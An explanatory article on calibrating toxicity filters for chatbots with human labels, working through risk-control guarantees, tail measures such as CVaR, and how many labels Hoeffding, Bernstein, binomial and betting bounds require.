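# How many human annotations a tail-risk guarantee needs

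## What does it mean to calibrate a risk limit with human labels?

Risk control is a family of statistical methods that let the developer of a machine-learning system promise, at a stated confidence, that the harm in the system's outputs will stay under a limit. People label how bad each output in a sample is, and the developer adjusts the system until the labels support the limit. Labels cost money, so developers want few, but a promise based on few labels has to be very cautious.

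### A filter and its cut-off

Suppose a chatbot sometimes writes toxic replies. A second program gives every reply a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and a filter withholds each reply that scores at or above a threshold λ. The scores alone aren't enough to choose λ. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025), whose set-up this example follows, points out that machine scores have no natural scale, so a sentence that scores 0.85 may be far too toxic for a workplace but quite acceptable in historical research. The program may also rank replies differently from the way people would.

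The developer draws n prompts at random from those users send, lets the chatbot answer them, and asks people to rate the answers. These n independent, human-labelled examples are the *calibration set*. They must not have been used to train the chatbot or the scoring program. Each rating becomes a *loss*, a number between 0 (harmless) and 1 (the worst possible). If the filter withholds a reply and the chatbot declines to answer, the loss is 0. One labelled reply therefore gives the loss at every possible cut-off λ. The loss is the human rating if the machine score is below λ, and 0 otherwise.

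The sample size n is the number of examples, not the number of ratings. In a public dataset of online comments that Chen and colleagues mention, up to ten annotators rate each comment, and the final score is their average. In their own procedure, the chatbot writes several replies to each prompt, people rate all of them, and the loss is the worst rating among the replies that pass the filter. A calibration set of 500 examples can easily require several thousand ratings.

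A loss belongs to a single output. *Risk* describes the whole population of outputs, the average loss for instance; Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, draw the distinction this way. Before looking at any labels, the developer picks two numbers: the target α, below which the risk has to stay, and the failure probability δ, the accepted chance that the guarantee turns out false. Writing λ̂ for the cut-off that the procedure selects and R(λ̂) for the true risk there, the guarantee is

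P( R(λ̂) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

δ bounds the probability of drawing a calibration set that gives a cut-off that breaks the limit, not the share of bad replies. If many developers each drew their own set and followed the same procedure with δ = 0.05, at most about one in twenty would get a cut-off that breaks the limit, and those developers could not tell from their labels.

Suppose raters give a mark of 0 for harmless, 0.5 for offensive, and 1 for severe. Suppose also that, with the cut-off at 0.6, a random prompt leads to a loss of 0 with probability 0.88 (including refusals), 0.5 with probability 0.11, and 1 with probability 0.01. The average loss is then 0.11 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.065.

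The developer doesn't know that 0.065. All they have is the average in the sample, which may be too low by luck, and so they work with an *upper confidence bound*, a number computed from the calibration set that lies above the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ. The simplest one for an average comes from Hoeffding's inequality and adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed average. With 500 labels and δ = 0.05 that margin is 0.055. Tighter bounds exist, but the arithmetic of this one is easy to follow. Suppose the target is an average loss of 0.10 and the labels come out like this:

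| Cut-off λ | Average loss in 500 labelled examples | Upper confidence bound | At or below 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.065 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.030 | 0.085 | yes |
| 0.6 | 0.065 | 0.120 | no |
| 0.8 | 0.120 | 0.175 | no |

The developer starts at the strictest cut-off, moves up, and stops before the first one whose bound exceeds the target. Here that means λ = 0.4.

Trying several cut-offs does not weaken the guarantee, even though each bound has its own chance of being wrong, because a looser filter lets more replies through and can only raise the loss. Suppose the true risk first passes 0.10 at a cut-off of 0.7. To end up above 0.7, the developer must have accepted the cut-offs just past it, where the true risk is already over the target. That happens only if the bound falls below the true risk at that one point, and the chance of this is at most δ, however many cut-offs the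 developer tried.

Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, introduced this rule and the (α, δ) guarantee in the form above. They had in mind systems that return a set of answers, such as every plausible diagnosis for an MRI scan, where a larger set misses fewer correct answers. They trace the idea to the tolerance regions of the 1940s, which are ranges that contain a desired fraction of a population with high probability. Their proof requires that the risk only rise or only fall as λ increases. This can fail if, for example, the developer also counts an unhelpful refusal as a loss, because the risk may then fall and rise again. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, dropped the requirement. For each candidate λ, they test the hypothesis that the risk exceeds α, and they keep only the values for which they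 can reject it after correcting for the number of tests. If they can reject none of the hypotheses, the procedure returns no setting.

### Why the worst tenth may matter more than the average

If the developer cares about severe replies, the average rating is the wrong thing to limit, because it can be the same with or without them. In the three-value example, the average is 0.065. Most users notice nothing, and one in a hundred gets a severe reply. A chatbot whose every reply was rated exactly 0.065 would have the same average, but its users would be slightly annoyed at worst.

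A system prompt (the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's question) can produce helpful replies on average and still produce too many toxic ones. Zollo and colleagues compared 20 system prompts and wanted at least 92.5% of replies to have a toxicity score of no more than 0.05. The prompt with the best average helpfulness broke that limit. Its reply at the 92.5th percentile of toxicity suggested a bomb to a user who had asked how to sabotage a roller coaster.

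Two measures from finance describe the worst losses directly. The *value at risk*, or VaR, at level β is the β-quantile of the loss, the smallest value that at least a share β of cases do not exceed. In the three-value example, the VaR at level 0.9 is 0.5, because only 88% of cases have a loss of 0, while 99% have a loss of 0.5 or less.

The *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, at level β is the average loss over the worst 1 − β share of cases. For β = 0.9 that is the worst tenth. It contains the 1% of cases with a loss of 1, and the other 9% have to come from the cases with a loss of 0.5:

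CVaR = (0.01 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.5) / 0.10 = 0.55.

Cases with a loss of 0.5 make up 11% of the total, but only 9% fit into the worst tenth. Averaging every loss of 0.5 or more therefore covers 12% of cases and gives 0.065/0.12, or about 0.54, instead of the exact 0.55. The error can be larger. In a three-value example from *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions* (Oliveira, 2026), this method gives 20 when the exact CVaR is 30. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) avoided the problem by assuming that the loss distribution has no jumps. A later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to losses that come in steps, as human ratings usually do.

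Their 1999 paper also gives a formula for checking the result. CVaR is the minimum over all numbers c of c + E[max(L − c, 0)]/(1 − β), where L is the loss and E is the average over cases. At c = 0.5, only the severe replies contribute to the second term, and the formula again gives 0.5 + 0.005/0.1 = 0.55.

CVaR is less simple than VaR, but it responds to losses beyond the quantile, which VaR ignores. If severe replies grow from 1% to 5% and offensive ones shrink from 11% to 7%, the VaR at 0.9 stays at 0.5, while the CVaR rises from 0.55 to 0.75 and the average rises only from 0.065 to 0.085. Bank regulators came to a similar view after the losses of 2008. In *The market risk framework* (2019), the Basel Committee replaced VaR with expected shortfall, which is another name for CVaR, because it judged that VaR measures extreme losses poorly.

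CVaR is not always the right measure. Where harm simply adds up, as with small errors that each take a few minutes to correct, the developer should limit the average instead. A limit on the tail is also harder to support, because a sample of 500 from the three-value example contains only about five severe replies.

*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) extended the guarantees from average loss to quantiles and CVaR by treating each measure as a weighted average of the loss quantiles. The mean weights all quantiles equally, while CVaR at 0.9 weights only the top tenth. Chen and colleagues then applied tail limits to chatbot replies, using human ratings as the loss.

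### What caution costs

The cut-off of 0.6 in the table had a true average loss of 0.065, well under the target of 0.10, but the developer had to reject it because the bound was 0.120. This gap between the bound and the true risk is called *conservatism*, and so is the gap between the target and the risk users actually face, which is probably near 0.03 at λ = 0.4. With the same observed average, the developer would need 1,223 labels to accept 0.6 using Hoeffding's bound.

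Meeting the risk target can't be the only aim, because a chatbot that refuses every prompt meets any target without any labels. A filter that is too strict errs on the safe side, but each step down in its threshold from 0.6 towards 0.2 withholds more replies, many of which human raters would have called harmless.

If the developer doesn't want refusals, the chatbot can keep generating replies until one passes the filter. When a share p of the replies to a prompt pass, this takes 1/p attempts on average. Chen and colleagues measure how much sampling the filter requires by averaging 1/p over prompts, so prompts with low pass rates raise the result sharply. Suppose 90% of replies pass for half of the prompts and only 5% pass for the other half. The average is then 10.6 attempts per prompt, because the difficult prompts need 20 each, even though nearly half of all replies pass. This average can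 grow without limit as α approaches 0.

A third option is to send withheld replies to a person who decides whether to release them. This takes staff time for as long as the chatbot runs. The economic case for a larger calibration set is that the developer pays for the labels once, whereas an overcautious cut-off adds expense on every prompt.

The possible gain from calibration also depends on the scoring program. If its scores agree poorly with human ratings, even a perfectly chosen λ withholds many harmless replies to catch the bad ones, and adding more calibration labels doesn't fix that.

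### The same distribution

All of this assumes that the calibration examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the cases the chatbot handles after release. Bates and colleagues specify that this assumption doesn't cover the data used to train the model, which may come from anywhere.

That condition is hard to meet for a chatbot, because users change what they ask about and some of them will look for prompts that get past the filter. Prompts from one long conversation also aren't independent examples. The raters are part of the distribution too, because the loss is their judgement, so a guarantee calibrated on lenient raters doesn't carry over to a stricter public.

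Zollo and colleagues tested what happens when the calibration samples don't match the prompts a system later faces. They used 40,000 scored samples from ordinary conversations to compute an upper bound on the median toxicity of one system prompt, then compared that bound with the median toxicity on prompts people had written to provoke harmful replies. The bound was 0.00078 and the measured median was 0.00083, so the bound failed. The difference was too small to harm anyone, but more samples of the same kind would not have prevented the failure. A corrected bound, which reweights the ordinary conversations to resemble the hostile ones, did hold, though at 0.01541 it was about 19 times the measured median.

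Some methods don't need the assumption. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure that adjusts λ after every case and keeps the CVaR of the whole sequence near the target, even if an adversary picks the cases. But the procedure needs the loss after each round. If the loss is a human rating, the developer has to keep collecting labels indefinitely instead of labelling a fixed calibration set.

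### When has an estimate "stabilised"?

Developers often ask how many labels they need before the result stabilizes. The question has at least three meanings, and the answers can differ greatly.

Calibrating a risk limit with human labels may mean that the bound is no longer *vacuous*. A vacuous bound equals the largest possible loss, here 1, which was known before the labelling began. Getting below 1 is easy for an average. With ten labelled replies, one offensive and the rest harmless, the observed average is 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is 0.387, and the bound is 0.437. That bound is informative, but it is almost seven times the true risk of 0.065.

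Under a stricter reading, the bound must lie within a stated distance or factor of the true risk. Suppose 500 labels give an observed average of 0.065 and a bound of 0.120. If the true risk equals that average, the bound is 0.055 too high, or 1.8 times the true risk. That is close enough for a target of 0.30 but useless for one of 0.07. When harm is rare, a small distance can be a large factor. If the true risk is 0.001, a bound that is 0.01 too high is 11 times the true risk.

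Or the question may be whether the decision is stable, meaning that a new calibration set of the same size would lead the developer to much the same λ and much the same share of refusals. In the three-value example with 500 labels, the bound at λ = 0.6 typically shifts by about 0.008 from one calibration set to the next. With a target of 0.10 this hardly matters, and the developer will choose 0.4 nearly every time. With a target of 0.12 and equally good labels, the bound is almost equal to the target, so the developer would choose 0.6 with about half of all calibration sets and 0.4 with the other half.

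A decision can also be the same on every redraw because there are too few labels. With ten labels, Hoeffding's margin is 0.387, which already exceeds a target of 0.10, so no cut-off that lets replies through can pass, whatever the raters say. Every redraw therefore gives the λ that refuses everything.

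## What is the smallest number of labels that can support any guarantee?

A tighter formula than Hoeffding's gives a stronger guarantee from the same ten labels. The improvement is limited, whatever the formula, because a bad system will sometimes produce a clean sample by luck, and that sample looks the same as one from a good system.

### When no failures turn up

Suppose raters only decide whether a reply is a failure (loss 1) or acceptable (loss 0). The developer labels n replies, finds no failure, and wants to claim that the failure rate is below α. If the true rate were exactly α, the claim would be false, yet a clean sample would still turn up with probability (1 − α)^n. A developer who makes the claim after every clean sample is wrong that often, so the guarantee requires

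(1 − α)^n ≤ δ.

With δ = 0.05, this takes at least 59 labels for a failure rate of 5%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%, whatever method the developer uses to compute the bound. Unless the developer knows something about the losses beforehand, the same minimums apply to an average loss on a scale from 0 to 1, because every loss might be 0 or 1. Some methods need far more labels. Hoeffding's bound takes 600 harmless labels to support an average loss of 0.05.

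Manufacturers have used this rule for a long time. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, calls it the success-run theorem and gives the same count of 59. The documentation for the Python library "reliability" applies it to parts that must survive a million cycles. To show with 95% confidence that 99.9% of a batch will last, an engineer has to test 2,995 parts without a failure, and the test uses up most of each part's life.

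Solving for α instead gives the lowest limit that a clean sample can support, 1 − δ^(1/n). This limit is 26% after 10 labels, 9.5% after 30 and 3.0% after 100. Doctors approximate it as 3/n, which they call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder in a BMJ journal, uses the rule to criticize surgeons who declare an operation the method of choice after one small study without complications.

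Fifty-nine labels are enough only if all 59 replies are acceptable. Each failure raises the count:

| Failures in the sample | Labels for a 5% limit | Labels for a 1% limit | Chance of passing the 5% limit if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | 93% |

These counts come from the exact binomial distribution. In each row, a system whose failure rate equals the limit would show that few failures at most 5% of the time.

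The last column shows why a plan for exactly 59 labels is risky. A system that fails in 1% of cases is five times better than it has to be, but it still has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 replies. With 153 labels and three failures allowed, it nearly always passes.

The developer has to choose the row before labelling starts. Someone who plans for 59 labels, sees one failure, and then labels another 34 replies to qualify under the second row gets two chances to pass. If the true failure rate is 5%, the probability of passing on one of the two attempts is 7.5%, which exceeds δ.

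The number of labels needed also depends on which replies the guarantee covers. If the limit applies only to the replies that users see, withheld replies don't count towards n. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) studies a gate that decides which inputs a simple model may handle in place of an expensive one, and counts only the calibration examples that the gate sends to the simple model. With 300 such examples, no failures and δ = 0.10, its upper bound is 0.0076. If a filter withholds 30% of replies, getting 59 usable labels requires labelling about 84 replies.

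### The minimum for a quantile

Similar reasoning applies to VaR. The natural upper bound for the β-quantile is the largest loss in the sample. It is too low only if all n losses fall below the quantile, which happens with probability at most β^n, so the bound is valid once β^n ≤ δ. That takes 29 labels at β = 0.9, 59 at 0.95 and 299 at 0.99. With fewer labels, even a sample of zeros cannot rule out a VaR of 1, so the bound is vacuous. Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, trace this family of bounds to a 1941 paper by S. S. Wilks.

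The counts 59 and 299 appear again because the two claims are equivalent. Saying the VaR at 0.95 is no higher than some value means at most 5% of losses exceed that value.

A valid bound can still be useless. In the three-value example from earlier, the VaR at 0.9 is 0.5 and one reply in a hundred is severe. A sample of 29 has a 25% chance of containing at least one severe reply, in which case the largest loss, and therefore the bound, is 1. With 46 labels the developer can use the second-largest loss as the bound instead. This bound is 1 only if the sample contains at least two severe replies, which has a probability of 8%.

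### Guarantees that hold only on average

Anyone who reads about conformal methods will meet smaller numbers, such as 19 labels for a 5% limit. These belong to a weaker promise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, keep the *expected* loss on the next case at or below α, where the expectation runs over the draw of the calibration set as well as the next case. In the chatbot example, their rule picks the loosest cut-off λ at which

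n/(n+1) × (observed average loss) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α.

The left side is the average the developer would get after adding one more reply with the worst possible loss.

The proof starts from the case where the developer can see the losses on all n calibration replies and on the next user's reply. They could then choose the loosest cut-off that keeps the average of these n + 1 losses at or below α. Each of the n + 1 replies is equally likely to be the next user's reply, so its expected loss at this cut-off is at most α. In practice, the developer can't see the loss on the next user's reply and assumes that it is 1, which can only make the cut-off stricter. A stricter cut-off can't increase the loss, so the bound still holds.

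With the 500 labels from the earlier table and a target of 0.10, the left side is 0.067 at λ = 0.6 and 0.122 at λ = 0.8. Conformal risk control therefore gives λ = 0.6, whereas Hoeffding's bound gave 0.4. If all the observed losses are 0, the condition becomes 1/(n+1) ≤ α, so a 5% target needs 19 labels and a 1% target needs 99. Each failure adds only 20 labels to the 5% count, which rises to 39, 59 and 79 for one, two and three failures.

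At α = 0.05, a rule that ignores the order of its calibration examples cannot release a harmful example after seeing fewer than 19 harmless ones and still be valid on average. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) gives an exact test for such rules. The test takes any n + 1 examples, holds out each in turn, calibrates the rule on the rest, and adds up the losses on the held-out examples. The rule is valid on average exactly when this total never exceeds (n + 1)α. Suppose one example is harmful and the other n are harmless. If the rule releases the harmful one after seeing the n harmless ones, the total is at least 1, so n + 1 must be at least 1/α.

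Conformal risk control leaves part of its risk budget unused in larger samples. Bai and Ramdas tested a refinement on image classification with 50 calibration examples and a risk target of 15%. The refinement raised the average risk from 14.21% to 14.95% and cut the average number of answers per image from 10.77 to 8.92.

Their test covers every distribution in which the order of the examples carries no information, including some in which the examples aren't independent. With independent draws and a single cut-off to accept or reject, seven labels with no failures are enough to keep the average loss below 5%. A system with failure rate p passes the check and then fails on the next case with probability p(1 − p)^7, which is never more than 0.0491. But a system that fails one time in eight passes this check 39% of the time, and whenever it does, its users face a failure rate of 12.5%. The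 average loss stays below 5% only because the other 61% of calibration sets lead to a chatbot that refuses everything, which has a loss of 0.

### How far one calibration set can miss

The average guarantee holds over many calibration sets, but a deployed system uses only one. For yes/no losses, conformal risk control is the same as *split conformal prediction*, an older method that returns a set of answers meant to contain the right one in a share 1 − α of cases. That share is called the coverage, and one minus the coverage is the failure rate. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, shows that, if no two scores tie, the long-run coverage varies from one calibration set to the next according to a beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is α(n + 1) rounded down. This distribution depends only on n and α, not on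 the model or the data. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the average guarantee fixes only the distribution's mean.

For a target failure rate of 10%, the distribution gives:

| Labels | Chance that the failure rate exceeds 10% | Exceeds 12% | Exceeds 15% | Range for the middle 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43% | 27% | 11% | 4.0% to 17.4% |
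| 200 | 47% | 16% | 1.5% | 6.7% to 13.6% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 2% | under 0.01% | 8.5% to 11.6% |

As the number of labels grows, the failure rate tends to exceed the 10% target by less, but the chance of exceeding it rises towards one half, because the failure rates gather around 10% from both sides. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends 1,000 labels for most purposes, and with that many the excess is usually under two percentage points. According to Marques's table, 128 labels put the coverage within five percentage points of 90% with probability 95%, but getting within one point with the same probability takes 3,448.

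Experiments show the same pattern for losses other than yes/no. Snell and Griffiths calibrated a system that lists the objects in a photo, using 1,000 labelled photos at a time, to limit the share of objects it missed. Conformal risk control exceeded the target in 43.76% of 10,000 random splits. The rule of Bates and colleagues with Hoeffding's bound never exceeded it, but listed an average of 3.57 objects per photo, compared with 2.93 for conformal risk control. In a simulation with ten labels and a target of 0.4, conformal risk control exceeded the target in 20.92% of trials.

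A company that recalibrates hundreds of systems may reasonably care about the average, since good and bad calibrations offset each other. That argument is much weaker for a single product whose failures are serious. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average guarantee with one about a single calibration. The work comes from aircraft design, where engineers want error limits for particular regions of an aircraft and have few simulations for each.

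*Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) does something similar by using a stricter order statistic, so that the one deployed system meets its target with probability 1 − δ. For a 10% target and δ = 0.05, this allows 1 failure in 50 labels, 12 in 200 or 84 in 1,000. The average guarantee allows 4, 19 and 99, so the stronger guarantee is much stricter at 50 labels but only modestly stricter at 1,000.

Conformal risk control, like the rule of Bates and colleagues, needs a loss that moves in one direction as the filter loosens. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) bounds how far the expected loss can exceed the target when the developer picks from a fixed list of cut-offs. With 100 cut-offs and 1,000 labels, the bound is 0.056, which is large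 for a target of 0.10. A developer who counts unhelpful refusals as losses should not assume that 19 labels are enough.

### What more labels can't mend

All of these counts assume that the system can meet the target at some useful setting. If it makes too many errors to begin with, it has to withhold some of its answers, however many labels the developer collects. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives the smallest share. Let μ be the average loss when the system answers everything, and let the limit α apply to the answers it releases. If it releases a share p, those answers contribute at most αp to μ. The withheld ones contribute at most 1 − p, because no loss exceeds 1. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), and rearranging gives

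share withheld ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

One of Kotte's examples is a language model with 72 billion parameters that extracts names from text, with μ = 0.24. For a target of 0.10, the formula gives 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%. Suppose the model gets 760 of 1,000 texts entirely right and 240 entirely wrong. If it releases all the right outputs, it can add 84 wrong ones before the error rate passes 10%. It must withhold the other 156, or 15.6% of the texts.

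That minimum is the best case, because reaching it requires a score that perfectly separates right outputs from wrong ones. If the score is unrelated to the errors, every selection has an error rate of 24% and the model has to withhold everything. The minimum also rises when errors are partial, because withholding an output then removes less harm. If no single loss were above 0.5, it would be 0.14/0.40, or 35%.

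The minimum is slightly lower, at μ − α (14% here), if the limit applies to all prompts and a refusal counts as a loss of 0, as in the chatbot example.

The minimum share of answers that a valid system can withhold varies widely across Kotte's datasets. With a target of 0.10 and results averaged over five smaller models, the minimum is zero for extracting structured records, where μ is 0.033, and 78% for one set of open factual questions, where μ is 0.804. A better scoring program can bring the share withheld closer to the minimum, but only a better model or a looser target can lower the minimum.

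Checking μ before paying for a large calibration set makes sense, but the check also needs labels. To allow for sampling error, Kotte subtracts √(ln(2/δ)/2n)/(1 − α) from the estimated minimum. If the observed error is 0.24, the target is 0.10 and δ = 0.05, 100 labels are enough to prove only that the model must withhold at least 0.5% of its outputs, while 1,000 labels raise that figure to 10.8%.

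## How do Hoeffding, Bernstein and likelihood-based bounds compare on an average loss?

Hoeffding's bound is the easiest to compute but often the widest. In the chatbot example, it led the developer to reject a cut-off that actually met the target. Bernstein bounds also account for how much the losses vary, and likelihood-based bounds account for how probable the whole sample would be under each possible risk. When failures are rare, these bounds can reach the same precision as Hoeffding's with less than a tenth of the labels.

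### Hoeffding's bound uses only the range

Write R̂ for the observed average loss and R for the true risk. Hoeffding's upper bound is

R̂ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, derives it from an argument that also leads to Bernstein's bound. Let D = R − R̂ be the amount by which the sample understates the risk, and take any number s > 0. The quantity e^(sD) is never negative, so by Markov's inequality it reaches 1/δ times its own average with probability at most δ. If that average is no more than e^(g(s)), then taking logarithms gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

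D ≤ (g(s) + ln(1/δ))/s.

A larger s shrinks the part that contains δ, but g(s) grows faster than s, so some value in between is best.

For independent losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding proved that g(s) = s²/(8n) is always enough. The best s is then √(8n·ln(1/δ)), and the right-hand side becomes the margin above. The 8 comes from the largest variance such a loss can have, 1/4, which occurs only when the loss is 0 half the time and 1 half the time.

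Hoeffding's margin doesn't depend on the observed losses. A chatbot that fails in 2% of cases has a loss variance of 0.0196, about a thirteenth of the 1/4 for one that fails half the time, yet both get the same margin. Aldirawi and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality in their guarantee for losses that rise and fall, but they point out this weakness and add a version that uses the variance.

### Bernstein's bound adds the variance

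If the developer knew the variance σ² of the loss, the same argument would give a margin of

√(2σ²·ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n).

The square root shrinks with the variance. The other term covers rare large losses, which a small variance doesn't exclude.

In practice the variance has to come from the same labels as the average. Maurer and Pontil worked out what that costs in 2009, and Kotte uses their empirical Bernstein bound:

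R̂ + √(2V·ln(2/δ)/n) + 7·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the observed variance. The sample may understate the variance as well as the average, so the proof gives half of δ to each error, which turns ln(1/δ) into ln(2/δ). The last term also grows about sevenfold.

If the sample contains no failures, V is 0 and only that last term remains. With δ = 0.05, it is about 8.6/(n − 1). Supporting a 5% limit therefore takes 174 failure-free labels with this bound, 600 with Hoeffding's, and at least 59 with any method. For a 1% limit, the counts are 862, 14,979 and 299.

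The constants in any formula of this type are worth checking before use. In his experiments, Gorriz uses what he calls an empirical-Bernstein-style bound, with ln(1/δ) and 2/3 in place of ln(2/δ) and 7/3. After 100 clean labels and with δ = 0.05, that formula gives a bound of 0.020. But a system with a failure rate of 2.5% produces 100 clean labels 8% of the time, so the bound would fail more often than the 5% that δ allows.

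### Bounds from the likelihood

For yes/no losses, the developer can compute the probability of the sample directly. Suppose k of n replies are failures. The exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the failure rate u at which k or fewer failures would turn up with probability δ:

Σ C(n, i)·uⁱ·(1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed over i = 0, …, k.

With k = 0, this bound is the zero-failure rule. No other bound that depends only on k and never falls as k rises can be lower. If one were lower for some k, the true rate could lie between the two bounds. At that rate, the other bound would fail whenever k or fewer failures occurred, which happens with probability above δ.

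The relative-entropy bound is slightly wider but also works for partial losses such as 0.5. It needs a measure of how far one rate is from another:

kl(a‖b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The upper bound is the largest u for which n·kl(R̂‖u) ≤ ln(1/δ). The proof uses the same e^(sD) argument, but with the exact average for yes/no losses instead of Hoeffding's simpler s²/(8n). The bound also holds for partial losses because, among all losses between 0 and 1 with a given mean, yes/no losses make that average largest.

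For yes/no labels, e^(−n·kl(R̂‖u)) is a likelihood ratio. It is the probability of the observed labels if the failure rate were u, divided by their probability if the rate were R̂, the best-fitting rate. With δ = 0.05, the bound rules out every rate above R̂ that makes the labels less than a twentieth as probable as R̂ does. With one failure in 50 labels, it rules out every rate above 0.110.

The relative-entropy bound is never wider than Hoeffding's, because kl(a‖b) is at least 2(a − b)² (Pinsker's inequality). Replacing kl(a‖b) with 2(a − b)² and solving for u gives Hoeffding's formula.

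These are the upper bounds for an observed failure rate of 2% with δ = 0.05:

| Labels | Failures | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Relative entropy | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.110 | 0.091 |
| 200 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.059 | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.037 | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.024 |

A developer with a 5% limit could accept this system after 200 labels using the exact binomial bound, while Hoeffding's bound is still above the limit at 1,000. Even at 5,000 labels the difference is large. The exact bound is 0.0036 above the observed rate, and Hoeffding's would need more than 100,000 labels to come that close.

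### Why Bernstein loses to Hoeffding at 50 labels

With 50 labels, the last term of the Bernstein bound is 0.176, which is more than Hoeffding's whole margin of 0.173. The Bernstein bound would therefore be wider than Hoeffding's even if all 50 ratings were identical and the observed variance were zero.

To find where the order changes, call Hoeffding's margin H and Bernstein's last term B. Bernstein is narrower when

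√(2V·ln(2/δ)/n) ≤ H − B.

If B is larger than H, no variance satisfies this. Otherwise both sides can be squared, and the condition becomes

V ≤ n(H − B)²/(2·ln(2/δ)).

With δ = 0.05, the Bernstein bound is wider than the Hoeffding bound for up to 51 labels, whatever the variance. From 52 labels on, the variance determines which is narrower. For yes/no losses, Bernstein becomes narrower at about 107 labels if the observed failure rate is 2%, about 447 if it is 10%, and about 3,900 if it is 20%.

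B shrinks like 1/n and H like 1/√n, so B becomes negligible relative to H as n grows. The condition for Bernstein to give a tighter bound than Hoeffding then approaches V ≤ ln(1/δ)/(4·ln(2/δ)), or 0.203 here. A yes/no loss with a failure rate above 28% has a larger variance than that, so Hoeffding stays tighter for it at any number of labels.

Kotte derives a similar condition but uses ln(2/δ) in both bounds, which makes his Hoeffding bound slightly wider than necessary. In his version, the limit on the variance approaches 1/4 as the number of labels grows, and at δ = 0.10 the Bernstein bound can be tighter than Hoeffding's with 35 or more labels.

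### Partial losses and the betting bound

The chatbot's ratings can be 0, 0.5 or 1, so the exact binomial bound doesn't apply to them. The relative-entropy bound does, but it must also hold when every loss is 0 or 1. Losses like that with the same mean as the ratings, 0.065, would have a variance of 0.061, while the ratings have a variance of only 0.033.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed a bound that can benefit from the smaller variance without Bernstein's large last term. It describes the test as a game. To test whether the risk could be as high as u, a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that losses will be lower. After each label with loss ℓ, the wealth is multiplied by

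1 + κ(u − ℓ),

where κ is the stake, fixed before the label is seen. If the true risk is u or more, this multiplier is at most 1 on average, so the gambler can't expect to gain. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, a result called Ville's inequality. With δ = 0.05 the developer rejects every u at which the wealth reaches 20, and the smallest rejected value is the upper bound.

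The next table applies the bounds to the chatbot's ratings, assuming the three values appear in exactly their true proportions. The gambler's stake is 0.5 throughout.

| Bound | Value with 500 labels | Labels needed to get down to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.120 | 1,223 |
| Bernstein | 0.104 | 591 |
| Relative entropy | 0.095 | 391 |
| Betting, stake 0.5 | 0.087 | 242 |

So the developer could have accepted the cut-off of 0.6 with the 500 labels already collected, using either the relative-entropy or the betting bound. Because the Bernstein bound uses the true variance, it becomes tighter than the relative-entropy bound here, but only at about 4,000 labels.

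A stake of 0.5 happens to suit these ratings. The best constant stake, about 0.67, would need 222 labels, while a timid stake of 0.1 would need 902. The developer doesn't know the best stake in advance, so practical versions adjust it as the labels come in. Kotte's rule is

κ = (u − m)/(u(1 − u)),

where m is the average of the losses so far, with κ kept between 0 and 0.5. There is no bet on the first label.

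Without that cap, the wealth would be a likelihood ratio for yes/no losses. A harmless reply would multiply the wealth by (1 − m)/(1 − u) and a failure by m/u. The numerators are the probabilities of the two outcomes if the failure rate is m, and the denominators are their probabilities if it is u. The final wealth would therefore compare how well the running average and u predicted the labels. The relative-entropy bound makes nearly the same comparison, but it replaces the running average with the best-fitting rate for the whole sample, which is known only after the labelling is finished.

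The cap limits the loss from any single label to half the gambler's wealth. Without it, the gambler would lose everything at the first failure after a run of harmless replies, because m would be 0, and could never recover. But smaller stakes also slow the gains. With δ = 0.05, Kotte's rule needs 123 clean labels to support a 5% limit, about twice the minimum of 59.

When the stakes change along the way, the result depends on the order of the labels. Trying many orders and reporting the best result would invalidate the bound. Kotte fixes 22 orders in advance and uses the lowest final wealth, which keeps the bound valid but gives up some of the advantage.

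### Labels needed to come within twice the true risk

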